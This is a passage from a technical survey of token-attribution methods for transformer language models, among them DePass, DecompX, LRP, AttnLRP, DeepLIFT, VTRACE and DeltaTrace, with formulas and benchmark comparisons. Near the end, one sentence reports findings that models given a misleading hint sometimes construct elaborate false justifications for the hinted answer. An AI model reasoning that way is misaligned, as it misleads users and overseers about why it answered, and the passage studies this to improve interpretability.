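Dividing the output this way handles a problem that makes raw attention weights hard to interpret, which is that the vector at one position can mix information from several inputs. If a head copies from the position of "Mary", and part of the vector there came from "John", that part is still attributed to "John" after the copy.

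In the MLP block, neuron $k$ has input weights $f_k$, a recorded activation $a_{i,k}$ and an output vector $v_k$. DePass shares the activation with a softmax over the parts:

$$\alpha_{i,m,k} = \frac{\exp(f_k \cdot x'_{i,m})}{\sum_{m'} \exp(f_k \cdot x'_{i,m'})}, \qquad x^{\text{new}}_{i,m} = x'_{i,m} + \sum_k \alpha_{i,m,k}\, a_{i,k}\, v_k.$$

After the last layer, multiplying each part at the final position by the output weights for an answer gives that token's score.

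For the prompt "The capital of France is" and the answer "Paris", "capital" scores 8.94 and "France" 5.06. The other four tokens, including a marker for the start of the text, each score between −0.30 and 1.20. The six scores add up to the logit for "Paris", 17.12. For the answer "known", "capital" scores 6.00 and "France" only 1.80.

The price is storage. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs up to 1,000 vectors at every position, where an ordinary run needs one.

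### Sharing out a neuron's activation

The softmax rule gives a positive share of a neuron's output even to a token that contributes nothing to its input, because $\exp(0) = 1$. For example, if three tokens contribute 2, 0 and −1 to the input of a ReLU neuron, the total input and the activation are both 1, and the second token still gets a positive share. The appendix to *DePass* compares the softmax with two alternatives. One subtracts the smallest contribution from all of them and divides the results by their sum. The other splits the activation in proportion to the contributions.

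| Contribution to the input | Softmax | Minimum subtracted | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.844 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.114 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.042 | 0 | −1 |

All three columns add up to 1. Only the proportional rule gives a zero share to the token that contributed nothing and a negative share to the token that lowered the activation. The softmax error grows with the length of the text. If one token contributes 3 and a hundred others contribute 0, softmax assigns 83% of the neuron's output to the hundred tokens that contributed nothing.

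Yet the softmax did best in the appendix's deletion test, which used Llama-2-7B and prompts about known facts, such as "Audible.com is owned by". Removing the top-scoring 10% of tokens changed the probability of the correct answer by 80.8% on average with the softmax, 64.8% with the minimum subtracted and 59.4% with the linear split. The softmax also did best when only the top-scoring tokens remained.

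Hong and colleagues probably chose softmax shares because proportional shares can be much larger than the neuron's output. Contributions of 10 and −9 give shares of 10 and −9 for a neuron whose activation is 1, and thousands of neurons like this could obscure the useful differences between tokens. A softmax share never exceeds the neuron's output. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a heuristic. It seems to be good at finding words whose removal matters, but it doesn't describe which tokens drove each neuron.

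The softmax shares also depend on how one divides the input. In "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the model splits the first word into "Catal" and "onia", which score 6.16 and 1.27, or 7.43 together. When DePass treats "Catalonia" as one part from the start, the word scores 6.38, and the score of "belongs" rises from 1.75 to 1.92. Both sets of scores add up to about 26.2. With a proportional rule, the scores of a word's pieces always add up to the score of the whole word.

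Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, had already used a proportional rule in BERT. Their method also freezes the attention weights and the normalisation divisor, and carries one vector per source token through every layer and the final classifier. If $z$ is a neuron's total input and $z_m$ the part from token $m$, the token gets

$$\frac{a(z)}{z}\,z_m,$$

where $a(z)$ is the activation. This replaces the curve of the activation function with a straight line through the origin and the recorded point. BERT also adds trained constants, called biases, that belong to no token. DecompX splits each bias vector $b$ among the tokens according to the absolute value of its dot product with their parts. Without such a step the scores wouldn't add up to the logit.

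### How the divisions did in tests

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX by replacing the highest-scoring tokens with the mask token used in BERT's training. On SST-2, the probability of the predicted class fell by 0.627 for DecompX, averaged over several cut-offs, compared with 0.416 for ALTI and 0.340 for integrated gradients. DecompX also led on three other datasets, by 0.072 to 0.143. Leaving the final classifier out of the decomposition worsened the results more than leaving out the MLP blocks or the biases. This supports the complaint that vector-length methods give the same scores whichever answer one wants to explain.

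Hong and colleagues tested DePass on Llama-2-13B, using factual prompts and sentences of the John-and-Mary kind. They removed the top-scoring tokens, joined the rest into a new prompt and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. DePass far outperformed gradient times input, integrated gradients, a gradient version of SHAP and three attention methods, including rollout. When they kept only the top tokens, no method had a clear lead, though the attention methods did slightly better.

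The measure takes the absolute value of the change, so a rise in the correct answer's probability counts as much as a fall. The shortened prompts are also often ungrammatical. The result shows that DePass finds tokens the model is sensitive to, but not that its scores are the right size.

The most interesting test of DePass uses misleading prompts. Putting a false statement before factual questions from the CounterFact dataset cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 57.52% to 10.16%. A linear classifier trained on the model's hidden vectors then flagged positions whose vectors looked untruthful. A rival method, TACS (truth-aware context selection), removes the tokens at those positions. DePass instead traces the untruthful signal there back to the input tokens that supplied it, and removes the same number of those as TACS removes.

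| Model and dataset | Misled | TACS | DePass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 10.16 | 25.68 | 43.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 3.30 | 16.03 | 59.16 |
| Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 33.05 | 43.57 | 46.51 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 46.14 | 60.10 | 51.90 |
| Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | 47.25 | 68.42 | 64.87 |

The figures are accuracies in percent. DePass did better in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were the two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, used here with two possible answers each. The large gains on CounterFact are good evidence that a suspicious vector often gets its content from another position, and that tracing the signal back is therefore useful. But the comparison doesn't include another way of tracing the signal, such as a gradient of the classifier's output, so we can't tell from it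 whether DePass's particular rules are responsible for the gains.

### The same division, run backwards

In a frozen network with a proportional rule for neurons, the logit is a sum

$$\sum_m g_m \cdot x_m$$

plus terms from the biases. Here $x_m$ is the embedding of token $m$, and the vector $g_m$ depends only on weights and recorded values. DecompX gets each term by sending $x_m$ forwards. One can also start from the logit, work backwards to find all the vectors $g_m$, and multiply by the embeddings at the end. With the same frozen values and the same treatment of biases, the scores are identical. The backward route takes about as long as an ordinary backward pass and scores every neuron on the way. The forward route needs more computation but gives the scores for every possible answer at once.

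Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, takes the backward route. It treats the logit as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it down from layer to layer without changing the total:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = f(x).$$

This is the conservation rule. In a linear layer, each neuron $j$ divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

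$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j,$$

where $z_j$ is the neuron's total input and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron with relevance 10, they get 15 and −5. Biases can absorb some of the relevance, unless one redistributes their share.

In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, this rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, because a ReLU's output divided by its input equals its derivative. Both are 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it isn't.

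Transformers are different because they multiply and divide computed quantities. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) shows how this affects gradient times input. For a product $f = x_1 x_2$, each factor gets a score of $x_1 x_2$, so the scores add up to $2f$. For a quotient $f = x_1/x_2$, the scores are $x_1/x_2$ and $-x_1/x_2$, which add up to zero. Normalisation has a similar effect because it involves division. Doubling every entry of a vector leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged, so the derivative in the vector's own direction is nearly zero, and the scores add up to nearly zero.

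Ali, Schnake and colleagues identified attention heads and normalisation as the main reasons transformer gradients are unreliable in *XAI for Transformers* (2022). Their LRP variant, CP-LRP, holds the attention weights and the normalisation divisor fixed, so all the relevance in a head goes to the value vectors. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations used LRP rules only in the attention blocks, not in the MLP.

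Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that freezing the attention weights leaves nothing for the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes those weights. AttnLRP gives half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value. The half that goes to the weights then passes back through the softmax by a linear approximation,

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big),$$

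with $x_i$ the softmax's inputs, $s_i$ its outputs and $R'_i$ the relevance arriving from above. The approximation leaves a remainder, which AttnLRP assigns to an imaginary bias. The justification is that a softmax gives equal positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero.

LibraGrad makes similar changes to the gradient. It treats certain quantities as constants in the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged, so any gradient method can use the modified gradients.

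| Operation | AttnLRP | LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divisor frozen | Divisor frozen |
| Activation function | All relevance passes to its input | Recorded ratio of output to input frozen |
| Attention weight times value | Half to each | All to the value |
| Softmax | Linear approximation with a remainder | Nothing passes |
| Gated layer, in which one branch multiplies another | Half to each branch | Half to each branch |

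The two treatments of activation functions amount to the same thing, and both match the straight line in DecompX.

On seven vision transformers, the repair raised the average deletion score of gradient times input, where higher is better, from 30.7 to 45.1. AttnLRP scored 44.9 and random order 25.4. Mehri and colleagues also removed the repairs one at a time from their best method in EVA2-S, a small vision transformer. The score fell from 71.7 to 65.2 without the attention repair, and to 49.9 without the normalisation repair, barely above the unrepaired method's 48.0. The cancellation in normalisation therefore makes attributions substantially worse in at least one working network.

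Whether to freeze attention is less clear. Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. A larger gap is better. For next-word prediction with Llama 2-7B, the gap was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 for CP-LRP and 4.05 for integrated gradients. On a vision transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the original CP-LRP 2.53. CP-LRP's score rose to 6.06 once it used the same noise-reducing rule in the linear layers, so that rule accounts for most of the difference on images.

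*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result with BERT. The researchers hid one token at a time and compared the drop in the logit with each method's scores. On sentiment sentences from SST, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. They blame the softmax approximation, which can badly misjudge the effect of removing a token. Freezing helped most in the middle and later layers. But AttnLRP did slightly better on their SST deletion test, so the ranking depends on both the model and the test.

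### Differences from a reference run

DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), compares a network's recorded activations on the input with those on a reference input that the user chooses. For an activation function, the basic rule, called Rescale, divides the change in output by the change in input. This ratio, called a multiplier, replaces the derivative that a gradient method would use. Multipliers combine from layer to layer by the chain rule, and a feature's score is its total multiplier times its change from the reference. The scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to the difference between the network's outputs on the two inputs.

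For the saturated function from before, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, at $x = 2$ with reference 0, the input to the ReLU changes from 1 in the reference run to −1. Its output changes from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is one half. The two subtractions each contribute a factor of −1, and these cancel. The score is $\tfrac12 \times 2 = 1$, the same as with integrated gradients, but without evaluating gradients at many points along a path.

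A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately. It averages the effect of adding the positive contributions before and after the negative ones, much as Shapley values average over the orders in which features can be added. For example, suppose a network computes $\min(x_1, x_2)$ as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At $(1, 3)$ with reference $(0, 0)$, Rescale gives all the credit to $x_1$, as integrated gradients does, while RevealCancel gives each feature half, as Shapley values do. Both divisions are complete, so the user has to choose between them.

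*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the choice of reference as DeepLIFT's only crucial setting apart from the rule for nonlinearities. DeepSHAP, an extension of DeepLIFT, uses a distribution of references instead of a single one.

### What an exact sum leaves open

The exact sum guarantees only that no part of the logit is missing, although Hong and colleagues present it as a guarantee of faithfulness. Any shares that add up to one give an exact sum. The scores would still add up to the logit if DePass divided every neuron's output equally among all the tokens, or gave it all to the first token. The three rules in the appendix all give exact sums but rank tokens differently.

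You et al. give a simple example in which the order of multiplication changes the attribution. AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, the three inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$. Both divisions add up to 24, and setting any one input to zero reduces the output to zero in either network. You et al. also built two small attention networks without a softmax that had the same weights and computed the same function in different orders. The correlation between the two networks' AttnLRP scores was only 0.79.

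To describe what happens inside a network, scores must depend to some extent on the order of computation, but that dependence isn't enough. The first network does multiply by 4 last, but that is no reason to credit the 4 with twice as much as the 3.

In practice, too, the scores often fail to add up to the output. Mehri and colleagues measured the gap between the logit and the sum of the scores on 100 images, averaged over the seven vision transformers. The gap was 13.6 for AttnLRP and 199.1 for a version of DecompX that leaves out the biases. It was 0.0 for LibraGrad combined with FullGrad, a method that scores the biases along with the input. *Revisiting LRP* also points out that LRP methods for transformers ignore the encoding of each token's position, which violates conservation and loses the relevance that belongs to word order.

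A small gap doesn't show that a method is good either. Scoring every pixel zero would leave a gap the size of the logit, and plain gradient times input had a gap of only 8.3. The LibraGrad variant with the best deletion score, 64.2, adds up maps from all the layers, so its scores count the same logit many times.

The more serious limitation is that a frozen division doesn't explain the recorded attention weights, which themselves depend on the input. DePass, DecompX and CP-LRP credit the second "John" in the sentence about John and Mary only for content that reaches the final vector from its position, not for shifting later attention away from the first "John". These methods can miss this effect and still get a high deletion score on such sentences, because removing "Mary" alone would change the output a lot. Attribution graphs, which trace effects between a model's internal features, also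 freeze attention and have the same limitation.

AttnLRP avoids this gap by propagating relevance through the attention weights. It uses a fixed half share and a linear approximation, so the inputs that determine those weights get some credit, but not necessarily the right amount.

### Rules that ignore the later layers

Conservation doesn't guarantee that the scores depend on the whole network. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined methods that pass relevance backwards by modified rules. It built on an earlier sanity check that randomises a network's weights from the last layer downwards and tests whether the heat map changes. A map that stays the same when the last layer is random can't explain the network's answer.

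Many LRP heat maps use a rule that keeps only positive contributions, because it produces clean pictures. Under this rule, the relevance at each layer is the relevance at the layer above multiplied by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix maps every vector onto the same line, so only the size and sign of the result can vary, and normalising the heat map removes the size.

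Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, the first neuron's share is 0.70 after one layer and 0.61 after two. If it all starts at the second, those shares are 0.40 and 0.52. After five layers, the first neuron's share differs by only about 0.002 between the two cases, even though every step conserves the total.

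The same thing happened in real networks. In the image classifier VGG-16, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for a picture containing both animals. Sixt and colleagues tested a small network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and found that the maps from several LRP variants, and from other modified rules such as guided backpropagation, hardly depended on the later layers. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, was the only modified method they tested that avoided this problem. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT's maps hardly depended on the later layers either.

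The criticism doesn't apply to every form of LRP. The proportional rule keeps negative contributions, and in a ReLU network it equals gradient times input, which doesn't have this problem. CP-LRP and AttnLRP use the proportional rule in language models.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that the maps barely change when the weights are random, but argues that they represent the input information used in the decision, not scores of the inputs. Sarpong and Commey similarly attribute such failures to using a method to answer a question it wasn't designed for. These arguments may justify using the maps to show what the early layers detect, but not to explain why the network answered "cat" instead of "spaniel", which is how people usually present them.

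The proportional rule gives noisy maps in vision transformers, so AttnLRP uses a rule that gives extra weight $\gamma$ to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's total. The user has to tune $\gamma$ for each model and dataset. As $\gamma$ grows, the rule approaches the positive-only rule, so a cleaner heat map may again be less specific to the class it is supposed to explain.

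## How is importance traced through text that the model itself has written?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes over thousands of tokens. They write one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a prompt gives the prices of two tickets as 3 and 4 dollars, and the model writes "the total is 7" before answering that the total is odd. To choose "odd", the network needs only the 7. An attribution over everything before the answer can correctly give the 7 most of the credit, but a user learns little from it about which parts of the prompt the answer depends on.

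Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured the problem in the language model Qwen3-8B, on a task of finding several linked items in a long text. They used AttnLRP to attribute the answer to all the preceding tokens. As the model's written reasoning grew longer, the reasoning's share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. They then ranked only the prompt's tokens and checked what share of the key ones were in the top 10%. Written reasoning lowered this share from 26% to below 10%, although the model answered correctly either way. Scaling up the prompt's scores therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because their order gets worse too.

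### Routes through a single run

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) represents one run of a transformer as a graph. Each node is the vector at one token position after an attention or MLP block. Each edge is a vector that a block or the residual connection adds to a later node, so a node is the sum of its incoming edges. An edge's ALTI score measures how close the edge is to that sum. Its importance is this score divided by the total of the scores of all edges into the same node.

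The algorithm starts from the last vector at the final position, keeps the incoming edges whose importance exceeds a threshold, and repeats this at the nodes they come from. It needs one forward pass and treats the attention weights as fixed. For sentences like the one about John and Mary, the routes in GPT-2 small consist largely of the heads that *Interpretability in the Wild* had identified, plus several that are active regardless of the sentence. Comparing these sentences with similar ones that contain three different names removes the extra heads. Processing fifty sentences took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search that reruns the network with altered activations.

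A route can pass through the vectors at a reasoning position, but it must end at a token's embedding. The embedding of the 7 that the model wrote counts as a source, just as a prompt word's embedding does. The graph has no edge from the 3 and the 4 to the choice of 7, because the model made that choice by picking a token from its output probabilities, which happens outside the network's layers.

### Attributing the written words in turn

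The obvious remedy is to attribute the answer to the reasoning, and then the reasoning to the prompt. Most methods explain one token at a time, so a chain of several hundred tokens needs several hundred attributions. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, treats a whole span as one target by adding up its vectors. An attention head contributes $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ from token $j$ to token $i$, where $v_j$ is the transformed value vector and doesn't depend on $i$. For a span $S$,

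$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij},$$

so the method has to transform each source vector only once, however long the span is. It scores each contribution by ALTI's closeness measure. The scores of the reasoning tokens then become weights for the target of the next pass, and so on for a few passes. Pan and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 130 times over existing methods, and even one such repetition improved the results. They describe the score as the amount of a token's representation that reaches the target, which is different from a direct causal effect.

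*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) applies the same idea to whole turns of a conversation. In one example, an airline's assistant tells a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single attribution points to turn 27, a tool's confirmation of the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist attributes turn 28, then attributes the assistant's turns that score highest, and stops when it reaches something the user wrote. When it reaches a tool's result, it follows a fixed link to the turn that called the tool. In this example, it arrives at an eligibility decision in turn 24, the customer's health reason in turn 23 and an insurance record that a tool returned in turn 9.

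On 685 conversations, the share of original sources that the attribution reached rose from 11–38% to 82–94%. The fixed links alone added at most 4 percentage points on the larger of the two datasets. Repetition also helped a scorer that compares only the meaning of sentences, without reading anything from the network, raising its share of sources from 39.8% to 76.5% on that dataset. But this scorer recovered the links between turns far less accurately than averaged attention weights did.

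The results show that a single attribution stops too early and that repeating it works well for finding where a statement's content came from. They are weaker evidence about what happens inside the network. Language models produced the reference answers, and Tang and colleagues say that their scores measure agreement with this annotation rather than with the model's internal causal graph. On the larger dataset, they also read the attention of a different network from the one that wrote the conversation.

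### Summing over every path

Following only the strongest links can miss evidence that reaches the answer through many weak ones. Putting the direct links between tokens in a matrix makes it possible to add up all the paths at once. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) fills such a matrix with scores from any existing attribution method, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the links into each token the model has written to sum to one.

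VTRACE, which Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Tracing the Evidence*, builds its matrix from recorded activations. It is for models that take an image and a text prompt and reason in writing. The network cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. For source $i$ and a later token $j$, let $f_i$ be the transformed value vector in one head, and $\Delta_j$ the vector that the whole attention block adds at position $j$. VTRACE first subtracts from $f_i$ the average over all image patches, if $i$ is a patch, or over all prompt words, if $i$ is a word. This leaves $\tilde f_i$, the part that distinguishes the token from others of its kind. The link is

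$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{layers}} \frac{\max\big(0,\ \sum_{\text{heads}} \alpha_{ji}\, \tilde f_i \cdot \Delta_j\big)}{\lVert \Delta_j \rVert_2},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. The link is strong if the network attends to token $i$ and what it copies points in the same direction as the total update. The MLP blocks play no direct part.

VTRACE divides the matrix by its largest entry to get $\widehat W$. The entry $(\widehat W^2)_{ij}$ is then the sum over all paths from $i$ to $j$ with one token in between, each path counting as the product of its two links. Higher powers cover longer paths. Since links only run forwards, no path among $T$ tokens has more than $T-1$ links, and the powers from $T$ onwards are zero. Let $R$ be the sum of all the powers:

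$$R = \widehat W + \widehat W^2 + \dots + \widehat W^{T-1} = (I - \widehat W)^{-1} - I.$$

This holds because multiplying $I + \widehat W + \dots + \widehat W^{T-1}$ by $I - \widehat W$ leaves $I - \widehat W^T$, which equals $I$.

Take an invented chain of three tokens: an image patch, a word that the model writes about it, and the answer. The scaled links are 1 from patch to word, 0.5 from word to answer, and 0.05 from patch to answer. Then

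$$\widehat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0.05 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \widehat W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0.55 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The patch's credit for the answer rises from 0.05 to 0.55, because the path through the word adds $1 \times 0.5$.

VTRACE's score for a token is its path sum to the target, multiplied by one plus the sum of all paths into the token. The patch scores $(1+0) \times 0.55 = 0.55$ and the word $(1+1) \times 0.5 = 1$. A path therefore counts for every token on it, and the scores don't add up to the output. But the extra factor corrects a bias toward early tokens, which have more paths to the answer because more tokens lie in between. If every link were 0.01, a token with 100 others between it and the answer would have a path sum 2.7 times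 that of the answer's immediate neighbour. The extra factor makes their scores equal.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the method with a picture of an officer, whose cap influences the answer through words the model has written, such as "wearing" and "badge". The patch showing the cap ranks 164th of 176 by direct links, 51st by the strongest path, and 2nd by all paths. More generally, the image receives only 0.7% of an answer's credit through direct links. This share rises to 1.6% with paths of up to two links, 6.2% with up to eight links, and 8.5% with all paths.

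The last step puts image and text scores on one scale, and VTRACE does rerun the network for this. In three extra runs, it replaces the image, the prompt text, or both with padding and records how far the log-probability of the written response falls. Suppose it falls by 2 without the image, 4 without the text and 8 without either. The Shapley values are then $\tfrac12(2 + 8 - 4) = 3$ for the image and $\tfrac12(4 + 8 - 2) = 5$ for the text. VTRACE multiplies all the image scores by one factor so that the image and text totals are in the ratio 3 to 5. The rankings within the image and within the text stay the same.

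### How the path sum did in tests

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, using the model Qwen3-VL-8B. Three of the seven haven't come up yet. FlowTracer, from *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), treats attention weights as capacities and computes a flow from the prompt to the answer, with the flow into each intermediate token equal to the flow out. It is meant to identify the words of a response that training should reward more strongly, and the paper doesn't claim that attention fully explains reasoning. HETA, from *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), combines attention with second derivatives and masking. ReAGent is a perturbation method that replaces tokens with plausible alternatives.

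The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. In the joint test, the evaluation removes or restores image patches and prompt words together.

| Method | Image only, insertion (higher is better) | Image only, deletion (lower is better) | Joint, insertion | Joint, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 0.509 | 0.454 | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| HETA | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.514 | 0.269 |
| FlowTracer | 0.563 | 0.397 | 0.526 | 0.253 |
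| Information flow routes | 0.577 | 0.389 | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| Attention rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |

VTRACE came first on every benchmark in all four columns. On another model, InternVL3.5-8B, it lost narrowly once to rollout and once to FlashTrace. The path sum matters most. In a separate comparison, removing it lowered joint insertion from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the rescaling of image scores lowered it only to 0.602.

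These tests keep the written response fixed. They remove patches and prompt words, give the model its original response again, and measure how likely each word is given the words before it. If the cap made the model write "badge", hiding the cap makes "badge" less likely, and the test measures this drop. But "badge" stays in the text, so the model can still use it to predict later words. The results show that VTRACE finds the parts of the input on which the response as a whole depends, but they don't show whether the cap's effect on the answer equals its effect on "badge" multiplied by the effect of "badge" on the answer. Testing that would require hiding the cap and having the model rewrite its reasoning many times, because its choice of words is partly random.

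### What a product of links assumes

Multiplying links along a path is exact when every step is linear and each link is a slope. VTRACE's links measure alignment instead, and their scale depends on the largest entry in the matrix. In the three-token chain, the path through the word counts ten times as much as the direct link. If an unrelated pair of tokens had a link twice as strong as any in the chain, all the chain's links would halve. The path would then count for 0.125 and the direct link for 0.025, so the ratio would drop to five, although nothing in the chain had changed. Users can also discount longer paths, but this tunes the score and doesn't correspond to a constant in the network. The best value was no discount for VTRACE's own matrix but about one half per link for a matrix from information flow routes.

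The matrix also loses the order of the layers because it averages over them. A path can therefore follow a link from a late layer with one from an early layer, although no vector can travel that way within a run. In addition, the link from the cap to "badge" measures what the network reads from the cap while processing "badge" to predict the next word. The network had already chosen "badge" one position earlier. The path sum can therefore be a good guide to relevant evidence without showing why the model wrote what it did.

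Another assumption is that whatever influenced a written step also influences the steps that depend on it. Suppose the prompt about the tickets also asks the model to write numbers as digits. This request strongly affects the token "7", and "7" strongly affects "odd", so a path sum gives the request a large share of the credit for "odd". But the answer would have been the same if the model had written "seven". The request affected only the token's form, while the answer depended on its value, which came from the prices. A path sum gives each link a single number, which can't separate these two kinds of influence.

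Walker and Ewetz acknowledge such simplifications and describe their graph as an abstraction rather than a reading of the model's internal computation. They drop negative links because signed products become unstable and cancel out. This also removes evidence against a step, which is a loss when the reasoning includes a rejected answer.

The opposite error occurs when the answer uses something that the reasoning never mentions. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a picture of a ball game, VTRACE marked the important balls but also a player and the edge of the table. It matched the effects of blurring single patches slightly less well than a rival method did. Yuan and colleagues conclude that VTRACE can miss important regions that the written reasoning doesn't clearly reflect. Such omissions could be common. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and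 colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier findings that models given a misleading hint sometimes construct elaborate false justifications for the answer the hint suggests.

Wei and colleagues' own perturbation method, AttriCoT, removes one sentence-like unit of the prompt or the reasoning at a time, measures how much less likely each later unit becomes, and fits a linear model to the results. In four reasoning models, the prompt mattered most to the first steps. Its importance relative to earlier reasoning then declined, but generally rose to a second peak between about 50 and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models were checking a tentative answer against the question, but they haven't yet tested this. Whatever the explanation, late steps seem to depend on the prompt directly as well as through the chain, so there is reason to keep the direct links in a path sum.

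AttriCoT nearly always did best in a deletion test on five datasets, though it has an advantage in that test because it also works by deleting units. A variant that needs less compute sets attention weights to zero in a single block and skips most of the later layers. On school mathematics problems, the variant scored less than half as well as AttriCoT, 107 against 231 for one of the models. Because the variant takes such a drastic shortcut, its low score is weak evidence against recorded activations in general.

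### Starting from the effect of masking

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids multiplying links between tokens. It runs the network twice on the same written response, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens masked by an end-of-text token. It then divides up the difference in the response's total log-probability between the two runs. Because the total includes every word of the reasoning, a price that made "7" more likely gets credit for that directly, without needing a link from "7" to the answer.

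As in DeepLIFT, the division works backwards through the layers using secant slopes, which are ratios of output change to input change. For a product, it multiplies the change in each factor by the other factor's average across the two runs. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 in the masked run to 0.6 in the original, and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 2. The output then rises from 0.2 to 1.2. The change in the value accounts for $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$ of this increase and the change in the weight for $1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$, for a total of 1.0. The scores for all the masked tokens add up to the measured difference, and negative scores mark tokens that made the response less likely. Since attention weights aren't frozen, a word can also get credit for redirecting attention.

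Liang and colleagues compared it with FlashTrace on 13 tasks using Qwen3-8B. For the retrieval tasks, where facts are planted among distracting text in the prompt, the table gives the percentage of the planted facts' tokens that each method ranked in its top 10%. For HotpotQA, it gives the percentage of questions for which each method found every supporting sentence within 30% of the text.

| Task | Deletion, FlashTrace | Deletion, DeltaTrace | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace |
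|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46.3 | 67.2 |
| Retrieve 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 39.6 | 47.2 |
| Retrieve 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 7.7 | 13.6 |
| Retrieve 8 values of one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| HotpotQA | 0.033 | 0.028 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 | – | – |
| MATH | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |

DeltaTrace had the better deletion score on ten of the tasks, with a large gain on mathematics problems. FlashTrace had the better deletion score on the three tasks that require several keys, but DeltaTrace found more of the planted evidence there, so which ranking is better depends on the test. On Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces some attention layers with a recurrent memory, DeltaTrace scored better in nine of the 13 deletion comparisons.

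The deletion test masks tokens with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses as its reference, so the test ends at the fully masked prompt from which DeltaTrace starts. FlashTrace doesn't use that prompt, so some of DeltaTrace's lead may come from this match. The evidence-recovery results don't have this problem, because they depend on where the relevant facts are, and DeltaTrace does better than FlashTrace on every task with such results.

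## What do the three kinds of method say about the same small networks?

Attribution methods often give conflicting results on real networks. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It is hard to tell in a large network whether two methods differ because one approximates badly or because they measure different things, but in a network with two inputs one can calculate every score exactly.

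### Two inputs, either of which is enough

The first network is

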